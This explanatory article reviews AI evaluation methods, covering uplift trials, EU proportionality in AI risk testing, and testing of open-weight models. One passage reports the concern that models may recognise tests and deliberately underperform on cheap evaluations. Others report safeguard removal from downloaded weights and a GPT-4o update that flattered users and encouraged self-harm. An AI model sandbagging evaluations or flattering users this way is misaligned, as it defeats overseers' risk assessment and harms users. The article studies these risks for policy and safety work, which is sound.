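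Even a well-documented study soon becomes outdated, and researchers can't rerun it on the next model as they could a benchmark. They have to recruit new participants, who will probably have had more practice with AI than the last group. Another interviewee said that people often confuse how well users perform with AI today with how well they would perform after a few more years of practice. Trials measure current performance, but a company deciding whether to release a model usually needs to know how well users would perform with that extra practice. Paskov and colleagues conclude that policy should rely on several studies with different designs, never on one alone.

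### Proposed solutions

The interviewees suggested solutions to most of these problems, and the paper matches the solutions to the problems. Some of the solutions were already in use, but the authors did not test how well any of them work.

Using a fixed model version is the obvious way to deal with models that change during a study, but it requires the most from developers. A company would have to keep one version available and unchanged for the whole study, label both the model and the software settings around it, and perhaps provide access through a secure system. It might be reluctant to leave a known flaw in place for three months. Researchers can download an open-weight model and keep their copy unchanged without the developer's help.

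Shared task libraries would spread the work of designing realistic tests and make results easier to compare. Developers would need to contribute tasks, including some that they now keep private. Conventions for control groups would address the problem that studies measure uplift against different baselines. They require less from developers, who would mainly need to use an agreed comparison in their own trials and state what it was.

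Researchers can deal with cheating largely on their own. They can offer an amnesty period after the study, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty, and then exclude the cheaters' data. But if the people who cheated were mostly those who were struggling, removing them makes the control group look more capable than it was. It may be better to keep everyone and adjust the estimate. In the invented example, a researcher who learned that a quarter of the control group had used AI could divide the measured 15 points by 0.75 and recover the true 20, as long as the cheaters benefited from AI as much as everyone else. Bonuses encourage participants to try as hard as a real attacker would, but they also give the control group a reason to cheat.

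Phased rollouts would avoid much of the recruitment problem. Companies often release a product to some users before others, and researchers could compare the two groups before the second gets access. Developers would have to plan the rollout with researchers, share data on the results, and choose the order for reasons unrelated to users' skill or motivation. This could work well for studying productivity, but it is less useful for deciding whether a model is safe to release, because the release has already begun.

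Trials remain slow even with these solutions. Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, according to the METR post, whereas the laboratory trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. The post proposes large trials about every six months, to check whether the benchmarks that companies run on each new model are still a good guide. This would work only if a company could tighten a model's safeguards after a bad result, which it can't do once people have downloaded the model.

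A later paper by a different team, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), gives more detailed advice in 33 guidelines meant to address the challenges from the interviews. It also covers whether the statistical evidence is strong enough to support the conclusion, a kind of validity that Paskov and colleagues left out because the interviewees' problems were not about statistics.

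In the laboratory trial, for example, the planners expected about 19 percent of people without AI and 40 percent of those with it to complete the core tasks. So few people in either group did that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its failure to find a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI didn't help. When Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

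The new guidelines set a p-value threshold of 0.005 for novel causal claims, ten times stricter than the usual 0.05. The trial's clearest success for AI was in growing cells. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80 percent of those with AI succeeded, compared with 63 percent of those without it. The p-value was 0.025, which would not meet the new threshold. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but it also makes trials more likely to miss a real danger unless they become much larger.

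## How much testing a model needs

A larger trial gives a more certain answer but costs more, and there is no agreed way to decide when the extra certainty is worth the money. In the European Union this is partly a legal question. The AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most capable models, but the legally binding principle of proportionality limits what a regulator can demand. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) examines what that limit means for AI tests.

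Carlos Mougan and Lauritz Morlock of the European AI Office led the article, which appeared in *Science* in February. Paskov is one of 22 authors, listed alphabetically after the first two, so her position doesn't show how much she contributed. Half of the authors work for the European Commission, whose demands the article's proposals would limit. They began collaborating after an AI Office workshop in April 2025, according to the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026), and wrote in a personal capacity.

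### Suitable, necessary and balanced

EU law sets three tests for a measure. It is suitable if it consistently serves a legitimate aim and is at least minimally effective. It is necessary if no less restrictive measure would work as well. It is balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit. Courts give regulators some discretion in meeting these tests. The EU's Court of Justice held in 1991 that the Commission needs room for judgment when a decision involves complex technical evaluations.

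To apply these tests to AI, Mougan and colleagues treat effectiveness as informational value, meaning how much an evaluation reveals about the risk it is meant to assess. They judge this by four criteria. A realistic evaluation reflects the conditions of actual use, including incomplete information and human error. A sensitive one can detect a change in ability, which it cannot do if models already answer every question correctly, or none. A specific one measures something that the feared harm would require, and a rigorous one follows the standards of measurement science. They leave the required level of each criterion to case-by-case judgment.

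A test's burden consists of its intrusiveness and the resources it requires. A test is intrusive if, for example, it needs access to sensitive parts of a model or interrupts a company's service. The resources include the work of developing the test and the computing power, time and people needed to run it.

The necessity test compares evaluations by their burden and effectiveness. It treats each version of an evaluation separately, so a benchmark with 100 questions and the same benchmark with 1,000 count as two evaluations. An evaluation is necessary if no other gives at least as much information for less burden. Economists call the set of such evaluations a Pareto frontier. "Necessary" therefore has a narrower meaning than usual, because a crude test with a small burden and a thorough test with a large one can both be necessary.

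The regulator decides how much testing to require by weighing what an evaluation would reveal against its burden, given how risky the model seems. The regulator also considers the company's size, how it releases the model, and how much of that burden it created itself.

### A benchmark or a trial

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a new model would help beginners carry out a dangerous laboratory procedure. It could require a benchmark of 200 questions with four possible answers each, which costs €5,000 to run, or an eight-week trial with 150 people, which costs €2 million.

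The benchmark and the trial could both be suitable. The benchmark is specific if its questions cover the steps where beginners usually fail, but it isn't realistic, because nobody has to do any laboratory work. The trial is realistic, but it has so few people that it could miss a fairly large effect.

Suppose the model answers 54 questions correctly, or 27 percent. Guessing would give about 25 percent, with a standard error of three points, so the result is not evidence that the model can do better than guessing. If the testers tried hard to draw out its abilities, the model is unlikely to help a beginner much. A €2 million trial would add little information and would probably fail the balancing test.

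Suppose the model answers 170 questions correctly, more than most experts do. The benchmark is cheaper than the trial but can't show whether a beginner would benefit, so it doesn't make the trial unnecessary. A two-day planning exercise for €200,000 would make the trial unnecessary only if it gave the regulator as much information. It would more likely provide less information for less money, and both the exercise and the trial would be on the frontier.

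One way to weigh the trial's cost against its benefit is to multiply the chance that it reveals a serious danger by the harm this would prevent. With a 10 percent chance and €50 million of harm, the expected benefit is €5 million, well above the cost. With a 1 percent chance, it is €500,000, well below the cost. Mougan and colleagues offer no such formula, and nobody could reliably estimate its inputs today. The law is also more lenient than this calculation. It rules out a trial only if the cost clearly outweighs the benefit, so the regulator could probably order one in a close case.

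### Starting with the cheap test

To avoid misjudgments, the authors suggest testing in tiers. Evaluators start with cheap, unintrusive methods and stop if the model clearly fails. They move to more demanding methods if the results are inconclusive or suggest a higher risk, or if the test is too easy to tell strong models apart. They continue until they are confident enough in their estimate of the risk. The authors say the precautionary principle in EU law also gives considerable weight to continuing.

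Their case study is a malicious user who wants a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three existing tests:

| Test | What it involves | Burden | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | The model sees the section of code that contains a planted flaw | Low | Failure is informative, but success is only weak evidence of risk |
| BountyBench | A wider range of tasks in conditions closer to a security expert's work | Considerable effort to set up several systems | How a model fails |
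| CyberGym | A larger and more varied set of flaws | Apparently the highest | A statistically firmer estimate of ability |

All three methods in the case study pass the necessity test, because each provides something that the others can't provide with as little burden. The decision therefore depends on balancing, which the authors say requires "a scientifically grounded normative judgment." They present the case study as a simplified illustration and compare the methods by description, without publishing costs or scores. They ask researchers who build evaluations to start documenting both effectiveness and burden so that regulators can make real comparisons.

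One weakness of the tiers is that they treat failure on a cheap test as reassuring. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide by the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, warn that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A model that deliberately did badly on the cheap test might never be given the expensive one. The opposite problem is already common in biology, where strong models do so well on cheap tests that the first tier can't rule much out.

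### Models that anyone can download

Proportionality can also justify more testing. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a report RAND published in May 2026, argues that most evaluation practices were designed for models that stay under the developer's control and fail to account for the distinct risks of open-weight models. Paskov and Rodriguez wrote it with Sunishchal Dev, who also co-wrote the *Science* article, and Stephen Casper, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center.

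Casper also led a longer paper on these risks, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). He, O'Brien and colleagues explain that people who have a model's weights can remove its safeguards or add harmful abilities, then share the result. Users have already modified thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and modified image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Safeguards can also weaken by accident when someone adapts a model for an ordinary purpose.

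The developer usually can't see any of this. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for abuse, filter requests and ban users, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says developers can't apply such measures universally once the weights are public.

A developer also can't recall an open-weight model after releasing it. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but people could keep using the one they had downloaded.

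A test of the released version is therefore poor evidence about what people will later use. The 2024 task force paper made a similar point about Llama 3's refusals. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) extends it to families of modified copies, arguing that a model can pass its evaluation and still give rise to many versions that would have failed, with no system for testing them before use.

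Evaluators can respond by testing the most dangerous version of a model that a capable person could make. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss by testing a copy it had altered for misuse. METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine of them. METR thought OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of the most urgent recommendations.

### One family out of 37

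Paskov and colleagues proposed four "proportional evaluation" approaches, which RAND's summary numbers PE1 to PE4 but doesn't describe individually. They then reviewed how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 through April 2026. One family met all four, and most met none.

The result is striking, but its meaning depends on how the authors judged each family, which the summary doesn't explain. If they relied on published documents, they couldn't have told whether a developer never ran a test or ran it and kept it private. The result is therefore a safer measure of the testing developers have made public than of all the testing they have done. The difference may not matter much to an outsider deciding whether to trust a model, because an unpublished test gives no reassurance.

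The summary also gives a single count for all 37 families, without separating the most capable from the rest. Skipping demanding tests could be reasonable for a small model far behind the leading ones, but it is much harder to defend for a model that nearly matches them.

Tse and colleagues cite the report for its argument that developers shouldn't simply reuse tests designed for closed models. Their own recommendations, which need not match PE1 to PE4, include simulated tampering, full access for auditors, and a comparison with what people can already do with existing tools. If a new model only repeats abilities that are cheap and easy to get elsewhere, publishing it adds little risk. They would require the most testing for open-weight models that surpass the best closed ones, and only simplified evaluation for those well below them. At the same level of ability, they would be quicker to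 treat an open-weight model as dangerous than a closed one.

### The case against heavier requirements

A small developer may lack both the staff and the computing power for the extra work of testing modified copies. If the testing requirements are too heavy, only large companies will be able to release capable models. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter that Microsoft (2026) also published, warns that concentrating advanced AI in a few closed models weakens competition and creates single points of failure. It adds that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, whereas many people can examine an open model and help fix it.

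Open models are also valuable for research. CSET's *The Use of Open Models in Research* reviewed a sample of papers and found that most studies that retrained a model or examined its inner workings needed access to the weights. Researchers using closed models did almost nothing but send prompts and study the answers. If researchers lost access to the weights, some of the work affected would be safety research.

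The *Science* article answers the point about cost more directly. It proposes weighing the burden of testing against the company's capacity and letting a weak model stop after the cheap tests. Small companies would not be exempt, and they shouldn't be, because the harm a model can do doesn't depend on how many people its developer employs.

The RAND report's emphasis on risks specific to open-weight models suggests an answer to the point about research. Outside researchers are good at finding faults, but if they first see a model when everyone else does, they find the faults after the weights can no longer be recalled. Staged release could keep much of the benefit of their work. The guide by Tse and colleagues gives the example of GLM-5.3. Selected security partners tested the model before Z.AI widened access and eventually published the weights. Z.AI co-wrote the guide, so this is the company's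 own account of its conduct.

Mougan and colleagues want to stop regulators from requiring too much testing, while Paskov and colleagues find that developers do too little. These positions are partly compatible, because a test that ignores what people can do with downloaded weights may be too unrealistic to count as suitable, even if it costs little.

They are harder to reconcile when a small company wants to publish the weights of a very capable model. The company's size is a reason for lighter testing, but publishing the weights is a reason for heavier testing, and the *Science* article lists open availability among the early signs of risk that could guide the choice of evaluation. A regulator might also say that the company brought the extra burden on itself by giving up the ability to monitor the model. The article names all these considerations but doesn't rank them.

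In the United States, the dispute is over whether the government should review open-weight models at all. In August, MacCarthy (2026) wrote in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the government's voluntary safety review apparently left them out, including Chinese models that many American companies use. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* defended the exemption. It pointed out that a review before release suits a closed model, because the developer controls the version customers will use, whereas an open-weight model "begins a different life once published." Paskov and colleagues start from much the same fact and conclude that open-weight models need different tests.
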